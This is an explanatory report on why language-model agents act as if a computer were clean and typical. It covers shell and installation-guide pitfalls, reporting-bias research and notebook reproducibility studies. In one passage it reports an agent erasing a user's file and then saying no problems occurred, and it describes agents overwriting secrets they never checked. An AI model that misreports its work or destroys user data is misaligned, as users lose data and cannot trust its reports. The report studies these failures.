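# Why language-model agents assume clean, typical environments: the training sources

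## What an agent assumes about a computer it has not inspected

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command or calls some other tool, reads the result, and repeats until it produces a final answer. People use agents to write software, run servers and sort files, mostly on computers that already hold a lot of earlier work. Agents often act as though that work did not exist. They write to a file without checking whether it already exists, or install a package without checking which version the machine has. In this report, the default-state assumption means acting as if the unseen part of a computer were clean and typical, without checking. "Assumption" is shorthand for a pattern in behaviour, and why models show this pattern is an open question.

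### Four commands in a project directory

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a small web shop in a directory called `shop`, with Django (a Python framework for the server side) and Vite (a tool that serves web pages during development). The agent runs:

```
pip install django
django-admin startproject shop .
echo "DEBUG=1" > .env
npx vite
```

All four do what the user wanted in an empty directory on a new machine, but each can go wrong in a different way on a machine that somebody has been using.

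The first command installs Django only if no version is already installed. Under the default rule in pip's *Options that control the installation process*, pip replaces an installed package only when its version doesn't meet the request. Any version meets a request for plain `django`, so the agent may write code for the current release and run it on one that is six years old. The command still finishes successfully, but code that would have been correct on a newer version later fails, and the error message may contain nothing about the installation.

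In an old ticket in Django's bug tracker, a user describes running `startproject` in a directory where one file, containing a single line of text, had the same name as a file the command creates. Django stopped with an error because the file already existed and it would not replace conflicting files. But it had already created some of its other template files, and a second attempt can conflict with those.

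Nothing at all announces the damage in the third line. A `.env` file is where many projects keep passwords and access keys, and developers usually keep it out of version control, so there may be no other copy. The `>` sign sends output to a file, and according to GNU's manual for the Bash shell, a file that already exists is first cut to zero size. The keys are gone, one line reading `DEBUG=1` stands in their place, and the shell reports success. (A user who has switched on an option called `noclobber` gets an error instead.)

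Vite falls somewhere in between. It listens on port 5173 (a port is a numbered address where a program receives network traffic). If another program is using that port, Vite moves to the next free one, according to its *Server Options* page, unless the user has set `strictPort`, which makes it exit. Vite's source code, in a copy hosted by Supermodel, logs a notice that the port is in use. An agent that misses the notice and loads port 5173 to check its work will get a page from whatever program was already there, and the page may look right if that program is an earlier version of the same shop.

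The clarity of a command's error has little to do with how much harm the command does. The directory conflict did the least damage and gave the clearest error, while the lost keys gave no error at all. Tools give clear errors where a developer has made them do so. Potashev's *Documentation*, a short patch to the manual of the version-control program git, records that git copies a project into an existing directory only if that directory is empty. For years, the rule did not cover one option. Wijen's *git clone* (2020), a later patch, reports that when a user told git to keep its own data in a separate directory that already existed, git destroyed that directory's contents. Wijen's fix made git refuse to copy the project in that case.

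An agent that relies on error messages to correct its assumptions about the machine will therefore miss important problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports more generally that neither the user nor the agent can reliably predict what a command will do to the file system, or see afterwards what it changed. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

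### What the agent has in front of it

Why would an agent not simply know about the `.env` file? The answer lies in how little it receives at the start. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. A separate program, the harness, runs the commands and returns their output. In the example given in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides, Claude Code is the harness and Claude Fable 5 is the model. (Terms vary. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, call this program the scaffold, and keep "harness" for the one that starts the test environment and grades the result.)

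*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The first prompt contains the user's request, the available tools, the current permissions and any standing instructions. It also includes a short message with two facts about the computer itself, the current directory and the name of the shell.

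Everything else (files, installed versions, running programs, stored data) is hidden state until a command brings it into the prompt. A harness that put a full directory listing into the first prompt would shrink the hidden state without any change to the model. This is one reason to take seriously the point in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent tests the model and harness together.

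The model has to choose a command anyway, and the choice amounts to a bet on what the hidden state is. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, put this in mathematical form. Let *Z* stand for the features of the environment that matter and that the agent has not observed, *x* for the request, and *o* for the observations up to step *t*. An ideal agent would hold the distribution

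*b*ₜ(*Z*) = *p*(*Z* | *x*, *o*₀, …, *o*ₜ)

and update it with every result. Before the agent has looked at anything, this is its prior, the probability it in effect gives to each possible hidden state. In one of their tasks the agent must load a data file whose format it has not seen, with only the file's name to go on. The prior is whatever the name suggests.

In logic, anything a record does not mention counts as false under a closed-world assumption and as unknown under an open-world assumption. The agent that overwrites `.env` has in effect made a closed-world assumption about its prompt, inferring that the file does not exist because the prompt does not mention it. A directory listing supports that inference only if it is complete, and plain `ls` leaves out names that begin with a dot. An agent could therefore run `ls`, see a directory that looks empty, and still destroy the keys by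 overwriting `.env`.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) found that models were more often too reluctant than too ready to treat missing information as a "no". It gave six models small sets of facts and an explicit rule for handling missing information. When the rule made a missing approval count as a refusal, five of the six still asked for more information in 21% to 46% of cases. Two of the weaker models also made the reverse error, treating as false what they should have left open. This is decent evidence against a blanket inclination to fill gaps with "no", but weaker evidence about agents at a terminal, where no prompt states which rule applies.

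### Not looking, ignoring, and trusting too much

The loss of the `.env` file has at least three possible histories, and from outside they can be hard to tell apart.

In the simplest case, the agent never looked. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, call this premature exploitation, meaning that the agent acts on what it learned in training before it has gathered information about its environment. They put agents into three simulated text worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task except to explore for up to 100 steps, and measured what share of a list of discoverable facts each agent found. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5%, and only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks alone. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model they tested, found 89.5%, so the deficit may well shrink as models improve. The measure covers only what agents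 discovered, so it cannot show what they assumed about the rest.

In another history, the agent ran `ls -a`, the output included `.env`, and the agent overwrote the file anyway. Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions in agents' working environments and found that agents regularly came across them but didn't use them. In one set of tests, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation in 97.54% of runs for a command that returns the answer, but used the command in 0.53% of runs. A guess about unseen state can't explain this behavior, because the agents had seen the relevant information.

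The agent may instead have found a half-built shop in the directory and assumed it was sound. In that case, it kept the existing settings, added what seemed to be missing and declared the job done without fixing an old mistake. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this acceptance bias. In its experiments, agents started from work that an earlier agent had submitted as complete although it failed the hidden tests. On tasks in code repositories, between 58.9% and 88.2% of the failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. This is nearly the opposite of assuming an empty directory, because the agent trusts the earlier work too much.

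An agent makes a default-state assumption, in the strict sense, only when it doesn't inspect the computer. A skewed prior about hidden files could explain why an agent skips `ls -a`, but it doesn't explain well why an agent would run the command and ignore the output. Including a directory listing in the first prompt would help an agent that doesn't look, but would do little for one that ignores what it finds.

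### When guessing is the right thing to do

Most default assumptions are usually true, and verifying all of them would take an agent too long. Ding and colleagues analyze the trade-off between checking and assuming in a toy problem where one of several boxes holds a prize worth 1. Opening a box to check it multiplies the final reward by a factor γ below 1, and committing to the wrong box earns nothing. The best policy is to commit without checking when the probability of being right exceeds γ.

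To apply the toy problem to the `.env` file, let *p* be the probability that no such file exists. Writing the file immediately is worth *p*, and checking first is worth γ. If checking reduces the value of the task by 1%, γ is 0.99, and the agent should skip the check only when it is more than 99% sure that the file doesn't exist. In the toy problem, however, a wrong guess only loses the prize. If it also destroys something worth *L* times the task, writing immediately is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and the agent should skip the check only when *p* exceeds (γ + *L*)/(1 + *L*). With γ = 0.99 and *L* = 9, that threshold is 99.9%.

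Suppose a task depends on a hundred separate conditions, such as disk space, permissions and the system clock. Each holds with probability 0.999, and no failure would be dangerous. If each check reduces the remaining value of the task by 1%, checking every condition leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the value, about 37%, while checking none leaves about 90% on average. The default-state assumption is therefore often good policy. Agents can be faulted only for skipping easy checks where the loss would be large, or for applying a prior that suits a new machine to one that someone has used for years.

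Qwen3-8B, another small model, made the optimal choices in 94% of box problems when Ding and colleagues put the probabilities in the prompt, and in 23% when they did not. The 94% score suggests that arithmetic is not the main obstacle, though some of the gap is unavoidable because nobody can apply the rule without the numbers.

In the data-file task, the same model, without the added probabilities, always tested the file's format before its first attempt at the code, however heavily the researchers penalized testing. Reinforcement learning did not change this. The task offered format tests as a named action, which a real terminal does not, but the result still shows that agents do not always skip inspection.

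Prompting can also make agents check more. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) introduced a method in which, before running an action, the agent tries to refute it by testing whether the conditions for it hold. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the method beat the strongest alternative by 14.9 percentage points with the model's reasoning mode on and by 25.2 with it off. These gains indicate that agents could check more than they do, though some may come from catching misread instructions rather than wrong assumptions about the machine.

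### From training data to an overwritten file

A model could learn to expect a clean machine during any of three stages of training, and the suspected sources are mainly in the first and last stages.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, and people writing about computers tend to leave some things unsaid, a gap known as reporting bias. The text also includes many installation guides, whose commands often assume a new machine. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It trains the model to imitate example transcripts, and the model can learn to expect whatever starting conditions those transcripts had. Reinforcement learning (RL) then has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards attempts that score well. Each attempt, or rollout, typically runs in a container, an isolated software environment that starts from a stored image and is usually deleted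 afterwards. A set of tests called the verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. If the container has no `.env` file, a command that would have erased one does not lower the score.

These explanations are plausible, but three things must be true for the training data to cause the agent's assumptions. Clean machines must be more common in the training data than among the machines agents work on. The model must have learned this skew, so that it gives too low a probability to, say, an existing `.env` file. And the skewed probability must change what the agent does.

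A model trained on biased text might still form an accurate prior, because other text in its training describes cluttered machines. It might also have an accurate prior and still act badly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates errors of belief from errors of action by estimating an agent's belief about the state of a small grid world and comparing it with the agent's move. This divides the loss into a part that comes from not knowing the state and a part that comes from acting against the information the agent has. The agents could see the entire grid, so the experiment shows how to draw the distinction but not how the loss would divide on a computer full of hidden files.

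An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show what it assumes either. An agent that thought a `.env` file was as likely to exist as not, but had learned in training that extra steps lower its score, would run the same four commands as one that was sure the directory was empty. So would an agent that followed a fixed routine and had no particular expectation about the machine, much as Qwen3-8B tested file formats regardless of the penalty for testing.

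No published study appears to follow one skew through all three links. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same data, except that the installation guides in one copy's training data would begin with a step for inspecting the machine. Researchers would then measure the probability each copy gives to finding an old `.env` file and how often each runs `ls -a` before writing one. If the copies differed in how often they ran `ls -a` but not in the probability they gave, the guides would have taught a routine without changing the prior.

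## What people leave out of text, and what models learn from it

If training text gives a model a false picture of computers, one possible cause is what people choose to write about and what they leave out. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They searched about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 and found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" occurred 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. Phrases like "my eyes" outnumbered phrases like "my spleen" by almost 400 to 1, although practically everybody has a spleen.

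Their crash figures are the most informative, because they compare word counts with real statistics. In the United States in 2006, cars crashed 4.3 million times and aeroplanes 83 times (counting every event that damaged a plane). The web text mentioned car crashes 1.7 million times and plane crashes 604,000 times. That is about 0.4 mentions for each car crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are crude, since people also write about crashes in other years, other countries and films, but it's hard to see how that could explain an 18,000-fold difference.

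The result also depends on the counting method. When Gordon and Van Durme used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text ("a person may breathe"), they found 41,215 claims about breathing and 16,890 about murder, partly because the program discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. A figure for reporting bias therefore applies only to one way of searching one body of text, and a different search can even reverse it.

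In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative activity with rules that speakers mostly follow. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Similarly, someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over exactly four. By the same rule, speakers omit what hearers can take for granted, so people seldom call a banana yellow but do mention it when one is green.

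Grice was less sure of the second half, the rule against saying too much. He thought that doing so might only waste time, and that a separate maxim requiring relevance might make the rule unnecessary. He also saw that surplus information can mislead, because hearers assume it has a point. If a setup guide mentioned the 340 old files in the reader's downloads folder, the reader would look for a connection between those files and the setup.

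Gordon and Van Durme add that people write about what interests them. Reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. Even an unusual fact goes unmentioned if it's trivial, they note, like a scratch on somebody's left bicep. Later work discusses the scratch less than the banana, but the scratch may be the better example for computers.

In *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky examined nearly 2,000 adjective-noun pairs in recordings of families and found that parents, too, mostly used adjectives to point out what was atypical, such as a purple carrot. Parents of very young children were relatively more likely to mention typical features. The researchers also tried to recover typical features from the language alone, using statistical models of word meaning, and found it difficult.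 Unlike a child, who can eventually look at a carrot, a model trained only on text has only the language to learn from.

Text still implies some of what people leave out. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme proposed mining sentences like these for common knowledge. A language model trained on enough text might learn from them without anyone designing a search for them.

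### From murder to bananas

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether models of that time overcame reporting bias. They took about twenty things that people do or undergo, from thinking and blinking to being murdered, and used US statistics to estimate how often each happens in a lifetime. Then they had three models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and converted the scores for these actions into shares of their total.

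BERT's scores recover a little of what writers leave out about breathing, but they overrepresent murder even more than the text does. Breathing accounts for 24% of the real total, 0.35% of the mentions in the text counts and 2.0% of BERT's score. Murder accounts for less than two parts in a trillion of the real total, 3.0% of the mentions and 5.2% of BERT's score.

Shwartz and Choi compared whole distributions using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The divergence from the real-world distribution was 2.94 for plain word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. By this measure, word counts were closer to reality than any of the three models, though only slightly closer than RoBERTa. The test put the models at a disadvantage because "breathing" is an unlikely word to follow "The person is", and Shwartz and Choi caution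 that a model's scores are not frequencies.

The models also tended to produce dramatic events when they generated text freely. When the prompt said that a man had turned on a faucet, the largest GPT-2 model wrote about running water in some attempts and sprayed blood in another. When the prompt said that a man had received a parking ticket, the model wrote that he was arrested.

Colour is a cleaner test because people agree about it and are easy to ask. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with the text of Google Books, where "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers mentioned a colour 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of the time for objects that come in any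 colour, such as shirts. The small language models they tested gave colours that were closer to those in the books than to the crowdworkers' ratings.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues at Cambridge and Google tested much larger models on the same objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). For each object, they gave the models a prompt such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and recorded the probability of each colour as the next word. Picking the colour that most often precedes the object in Google Books was right for 36.3% of objects, and the best small model scored 37.6%. The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 64.9% when the prompt included five solved examples. For single-colour objects, where writers most often leave out the colour, the Google Books method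 scored 43.9%, PaLM 80.8% and the largest GPT-3 model 82.3%.

Between the 8-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, the correlation of its answers with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while their correlation with the book counts slipped from 0.62 to 0.60, so a closer fit to the books does not explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues concede that two-word phrases capture little of a text, and that longer passages may well state that bananas are yellow. In that case, the larger models improved by learning more of what the text states, not by inferring what it leaves out. Either way, they learned the right answer from text that looks misleading when judged by phrase counts.

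Much of that accuracy depended on the five examples, though. Without them, the largest PaLM was right for only 42.6% of objects, and its answers correlated better with the books (0.66) than with people (0.46). The examples can show a model what kind of question it is answering, but five are too few to teach it the colours of some five hundred other objects. So the model seems to have held knowledge that a prompt without examples didn't bring out, and its answers to that prompt were closer to what writers tend to say.

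These language models are all long obsolete, and newer models may not share their bias toward the unusual. In *CounterCount*, Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) found the opposite bias in models that take both images and text. They showed 16 models pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some body part or other feature, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. Most of the errors gave the usual number. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes an earlier test with the same design, which added an extra leg to 91 familiar animals. These models were shown the evidence, whereas an agent that hasn't checked its environment doesn't have that evidence, and counting ears is very different from running commands. But the result makes it hard to argue that today's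 models default to the unusual because people like to write about it.

### An omission that scale did not repair

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that making models larger does not remove reporting bias for some kinds of omission, although the colour result might suggest that it would. (Pragmatics is the study of how context and purpose shape what people say.) They examined what people leave out when they write captions, the text from which image models learn.

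They expected language about position, number, absence and time to be rare in captions, no matter how many captions are collected. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog" because they have no reason to report which side the cat is on. They write "a group of cats" to avoid counting them. They don't mention that a picture contains no parrots, or that a ball in mid-air will come down.

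Kamath and colleagues searched four bodies of training text for keywords such as "left of", "under", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Many matches in a keyword search are irrelevant ("jeans under $25"), so they read 100 matches for each type of keyword in each body of text and reduced the counts accordingly. In LAION, a collection of about two billion images with captions taken from web pages, spatial words appeared in 0.3% of captions and described a position in about 0.1%, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

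They then built four multiple-choice tests, adapted from existing ones:

- *Position*: 412 photographs of two household objects, with four captions that differ only in "on", "under", "left of" or "right of".
- *Number*: 507 pictures of between 2 and 10 objects.
- *Absence*: 800 pictures of an object, with four captions that each deny it some property, only one of them correctly.
- *Time*: 200 pictures to match with a caption placing them before or after an event.

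The table gives scores for a small and a large version of OpenCLIP, which was trained only on LAION, and for OpenAI's o1, whose training data are secret. Human annotators scored 100% on all four.

| Kind of language | True share of LAION captions | Guessing | OpenCLIP, small | OpenCLIP, large | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25.0% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 97.6% |
| Number | 1.7% | 11.1% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 88.2% |
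| Absence | 0.1% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 64.7% |
| Time | 0.2% | 50.0% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 97.0% |

OpenCLIP does worse than guessing on absence because it ignores the word "not". Three of the four captions deny something true of the object, so a model that skips the "not" will match the picture to one of those three. The relatively good scores on number are consistent with numbers appearing in a larger share of captions, though the pictures in that test came from LAION, which may have raised the scores.

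Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, training length and the number of image-caption pairs available (from 80 million to 2 billion). More computing power didn't improve results on position or time, and it barely improved them on absence, where the error stayed near 87%. It did help with number, but they extrapolated that a model would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to count as well as a person. Captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that people who write in other languages also leave these things out.

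The title is stronger than the evidence supports. OpenCLIP learns by matching each picture to its own caption among a batch of others, and the objects named in a caption are usually enough to identify the right one. Kamath and colleagues note that such training lets a model ignore words like "left of" even when they are present. The training method may therefore be partly responsible, along with the captions. Several commercial models, none of them recent, scored above 90% on position, and nobody outside the companies can say whether this was due to scale, purchased data or a different design. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that more captions of the same kind did not teach this kind of model what the captions leave out.

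Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Kamath and colleagues had paid annotators describe the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an older caption collection, 2 of the 100 captions used negation and 2 referred to time. With instructions that asked for all four kinds of information, 52 used negation and 44 referred to time, while counting rose from 23 to 39 and position from 8 to 14. The other two sets asked only for counts and positions. Both increased with these instructions, but references to time did not, and at most 12 captions used negation. Requiring at least 50 words under the COCO instructions about doubled the number of counts and positions, but none of the 50 captions written this way contained a negation or a reference to time.

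So people can easily state these things but don't unless someone asks. It is less certain that a model then learns from them. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set this way, so they assembled 26,000 examples, taking the counting examples from an existing dataset. Counting examples made up 39% of the mixture, the same share that annotators had produced under the team's instructions. Further training on this mixture raised one model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The control makes the result credible, but the gain over ordinary data is under four percentage points, on one of the four skills.

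Model-written text doesn't automatically supply what people leave out. GPT-4 wrote many of the captions for LLaVA-1.5, one of the collections, under instructions to include counts and positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the text but gave a real count of something in the picture in only about 6.0%. Many of the spatial descriptions were also wrong, such as "left of" for things on the right.

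Greater scale, then, was associated with better answers about bananas but not about "left of". Kamath and colleagues attribute this difference to the way colours recombine with objects. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same black, so a model that has seen many yellow things and many bananas can combine the two even if "yellow banana" is rare. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look almost nothing alike, so learning one helps little with the other. On this account, a model can fill a gap in the text when it can assemble the missing fact from parts that are common elsewhere.

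I find that persuasive as far as it goes, but the comparison is loose.

The colour studies tested language models on words, and Kamath and colleagues tested image models on pictures. The models also differ in design, size and training data. No experiment has varied only whether the missing fact can be put together from common parts.

### Why routine clutter goes unmentioned

No study has carried these findings over to computers, so the argument from here on is inference.

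In Gordon and Van Durme's counts, text mentions murder more often than breathing, because people tend to report the unusual and leave out the routine. When they write about computers, they likewise describe the port that was taken, the package that clashed and the install that failed halfway. This suggests that reporting bias alone would lead a model to overestimate how often problems occur. The obvious explanation is nearly the reverse, that writers leave out the mess on their machines and models therefore learn to assume clean ones.

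A little algebra shows what the direction depends on. Let *c* be the share of machines on which some condition holds, *m* the chance that a writer mentions the condition when it holds, and *n* the chance that a writer mentions its absence when it doesn't. Among the texts that address the matter at all, the condition holds in a share

*q* = *cm* / (*cm* + (1 − *c*)*n*)

Suppose that a port conflict affects 1% of setups, that a tenth of the people who hit one write about it, and that one in ten thousand of the others remarks that the port was free. Then *q* is 91%, for something that happens 1% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but the plane crashes show that distortions of this size occur.)

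Suppose that 60% of project directories contain something like a `.env` file left over from last spring. Such a file surprises nobody, so writers don't mention it as a surprise, the way they mention green bananas. It also has no bearing on what they are explaining, so they leave it out, like the scratch on the bicep. The same is true of old downloads, stale branches (abandoned lines of work in a version-control system) and half-finished configuration. People who report a problem describe what caused it, and people who write instructions describe what the reader must do, so both leave out routine clutter. Both *m* and *n* are therefore close to zero, *q* is based on a few stray remarks, and nearly all the text doesn't mention whether such clutter is present.

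What a model learns then depends on how it treats things the text doesn't mention. If it treated them as absent, and one owner in a thousand mentioned the file, its estimate of how common the file is would be *cm*, or 0.06%, when the true figure is 60%. The ClosureBench results suggest that models don't usually reason this way when asked.

Pretraining, however, only rewards the model for predicting the next words. A typical text gives a command, its expected output, and then another command, and almost never stops to mention an unrelated old file. A model that gives such a remark a very low probability is therefore right about the text, whatever is on the machines. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model's word probabilities match the probabilities of events only if its training text faithfully reports events in their true proportions, and names reporting bias as a reason why it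 usually doesn't. An agent's commands are also predicted words, so it could overwrite the `.env` file because writers at that point in a text go straight to the next command, even if the model has no belief about what is in the directory.

A good objection to this argument is that models can learn a fact most writers omit if other texts record it. Writers rarely mention spleens, yet any current model can answer correctly that people have them, because anatomy books exist. Text about used computers provides similar evidence. Guides to deleting stale branches are written for readers who have some. Many projects include a `.gitignore` file, which lists files that version control should leave alone, and `.env` is a common entry. People paste directory listings into bug reports. A large model has probably learned from such text that working directories are untidy, much as PaLM had learned the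 colour of bananas, and would reflect that in its answer if asked.

But an agent working on a web shop hasn't been asked about clutter, so it is more like PaLM without the five examples, when the answers leaned towards what people write. Besides knowing that directories are untidy, the agent has to connect a particular leftover with a particular command. The general fact looks like a colour, since "there may already be one" means much the same for files, branches and packages. The consequences look more like "before" and "after", since they depend on what is left over and what the agent does next. An old package changes which code will run, an old branch changes where a commit ends up, and an old `.env` file matters only if the next command writes to that name. If Kamath and colleagues are right about what recombines, larger models should soon learn that clutter exists but take longer to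 learn when it matters. This is a guess based on an analogy, and current models may already have overcome this difficulty.

If this argument is right, agents should cope fairly well with leftovers that produce an error message, such as an occupied port, because people post error messages and ask for help. They should cope worse with leftovers that produce none, such as an old `.env` file. There would be less reason to expect this difference if the whole cause were reinforcement learning in new containers, which usually have neither. An error message also helps the agent during the task, so a test would have to allow for that, perhaps by counting only the checks the agent makes before its first command.

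### What a count would have to measure

Nobody appears to have published a count of routine clutter in training text, or a comparison of such a count with real machines. Such a comparison could follow the example of the crash statistics. It would need a figure from real machines, one from the text and, for this report's purpose, one from a model.

The real-world figure would come from a sample of directories where people use agents. Researchers would record how many contain an old `.env` file, uncommitted changes, a second installation of the same package or a server that somebody forgot to stop. A typical person has tens of thousands of files, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, so the total number of leftovers would not be very informative. The count should include only leftovers that a common command would overwrite, reuse or collide with.

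The method of Kamath and colleagues would apply fairly directly to the text. Researchers would collect documents that contain shell commands, search them for phrases such as "already exists", "left over from" and "old version", and read a sample of the hits to see which ones describe something on a real machine. They should separate hits where the leftover caused the problem from hits where it was merely present. If the argument is right, the first kind will be common and the second rare. They should also count hits by type of document, such as installation guides and forum posts asking for help, because Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary with genre.

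Measuring a model's expectations is now more practical. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained to simulate a terminal. Such a model receives a snapshot of the starting state and some keystrokes, then predicts what the screen will show next. Researchers could leave the files out of the snapshot, write only that a developer had worked in the directory for two years, and enter `ls -a`. The model would then have to make up the listing. Over a few thousand runs, the share of listings with a `.env` file would estimate the model's prior, which researchers could compare with the share in the sampled directories. Training on terminal sessions may have shifted the model's expectations, so an ordinary language model should get the same prompt for comparison.

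Collecting the sample of real directories would take the most work, but listings from the web can't replace it. People who paste a listing into a question often cut it down to the files that matter, which removes the clutter the researchers want to count.

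## Installation guides written for a new machine

Most writers leave out clutter because it is irrelevant to their subject. Writers of installation guides also leave it out because readers' machines differ and one set of commands has to work on all of them. These guides resemble an agent's work more closely than almost any other text, since they state a goal and then list commands for reaching it. If models learn from pretraining text to run commands before inspecting the environment, installation guides are a plausible source of the habit.

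### Eight steps and what they take for granted

The commands below are typical of beginners' guides to PostgreSQL (a database), git and Django. Together, they continue the web shop's setup after `startproject` has created its files.

| Command | What it takes for granted | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| `sudo apt install postgresql` | Debian or Ubuntu, administrator rights, no older PostgreSQL | The new version normally starts beside the old one on port 5433, while programs go on connecting to the old one on 5432 |
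| `createdb shop` | No database called `shop` | Error |
| `echo 'export PATH=...' >> ~/.bashrc` | The user's shell is Bash | The file changes, but another shell such as zsh never reads it |
| `git config --global user.name "Ada"` | Nobody has set a name | The new name replaces the old one for every project that lacks its own setting |
| `git init` | The directory lies outside any repository | Git creates one repository inside another |
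| `git add .` and `git commit` | The directory holds only files that belong to the project | Git also records the old `.env` file, unless a `.gitignore` file excludes it |
| `python manage.py migrate` | An empty database | Django may skip tables that it has a record of creating |
| `python manage.py runserver` | Port 8000 is free | Error |

A duplicate database name, a busy port or missing administrator rights will stop the reader with an error. The other steps mostly run without one. The `createdb` and `migrate` steps can also cause a problem together. If `createdb` fails because `shop` already exists, an agent may reasonably think it can skip that step. `migrate` then finds last year's migration records in that database, reports that there is nothing to apply, and leaves this year's code running on last year's tables.

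On a new computer, the current directory contains only the project's files, so `git add .` adds nothing else. On a computer already in use, the command can put a `.env` file containing passwords into the project's history, and after the next upload anyone with access to the repository can read them.

Installation guides list some preconditions, usually the operating system and the version of Python or Node, but they could hardly list them all. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different starting states, and a guide with a branch for each would be useless. A new machine is the one starting point that every reader can picture and can reproduce by renting a server or starting a container.

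Guides written for a new machine also work on used ones because readers adapt the commands using what they know about their own machines. If `createdb` fails because the database name is taken, a reader who built a shop last year will remember it, at least vaguely, and choose another name. Readers don't write these adjustments down unless things go so badly that they ask for help. A model trained on guides therefore learns the commands without the adjustments people make when following them.

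### The author's own machine

Instructions for a new machine are hard to get right because the author seldom works on one. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) measured how often this causes problems when agents write the instructions. In their system, agents turn real software projects into test problems for other tools, and write the scripts that install and run each project. After every stage, the system copies the scripts into a fresh container and runs them again. Of 198 finished problems, 108 had at least one stage that worked in the agent's container but failed in the fresh one. The most common cause, accounting for 82 of the 170 such failures, was a build that relied on something the agent had installed or left behind. In another 47, the test scripts failed in the fresh container.

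The agents received these failures as feedback and repaired their scripts. Bouzenia and Pradel also gave the job to OpenAI's Codex, with the same underlying model but without their system. Codex delivered 91 problems that met the selection rules and had all the required files, but only 30 of them built. Codex lacked both the shared construction plan and the reruns, so the difference can't be attributed to the reruns alone.

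This script depended on something already on the machine that it didn't mention, whereas the earlier one overwrote an existing `.env` file. Rerunning a script in a fresh container catches only the first kind of error, because the container has no `.env` file to overwrite. More careful testing of this kind therefore makes instructions fit an empty machine better, but it doesn't check whether they work on a used one.

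The two omissions would also teach a model different things. It would learn to expect a compiler from guides whose writers forgot to mention one, and to expect no old files from guides that never mention them. Together, the omissions imply a machine with the standard tools installed and nobody's work in the way, which is very close to the default state that agents seem to assume. This is an inference from what the guides omit, and Bouzenia and Pradel did not study what models learn from them.

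For human authors, most of the large counts concern Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code, explanation and results. Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million of them from GitHub and tried to run them again. Later papers report the outcome slightly differently: *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) says 24% ran, and *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) says 20%. Both say 4% reproduced the original results. The second paper adds that a follow-up raised reproducibility from 4.90% to 15.04% by running the cells, the blocks of code in a notebook, in other orders. Order matters because each cell leaves values in memory that later cells may use, so a reader who starts at the top may lack values that the author had from running cells out of order.

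Samuel and Mietchen (2022), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested 4,169 Python notebooks whose authors had listed the packages they needed. For 1,485 of these, the listed packages would not all install. Of the other 2,684, only 396 ran without errors and 245 gave identical results, so 85% failed even with every listed package installed. The 2023 version of the paper reports a larger run in which only 1,203 notebooks (7.61%) finished without errors.

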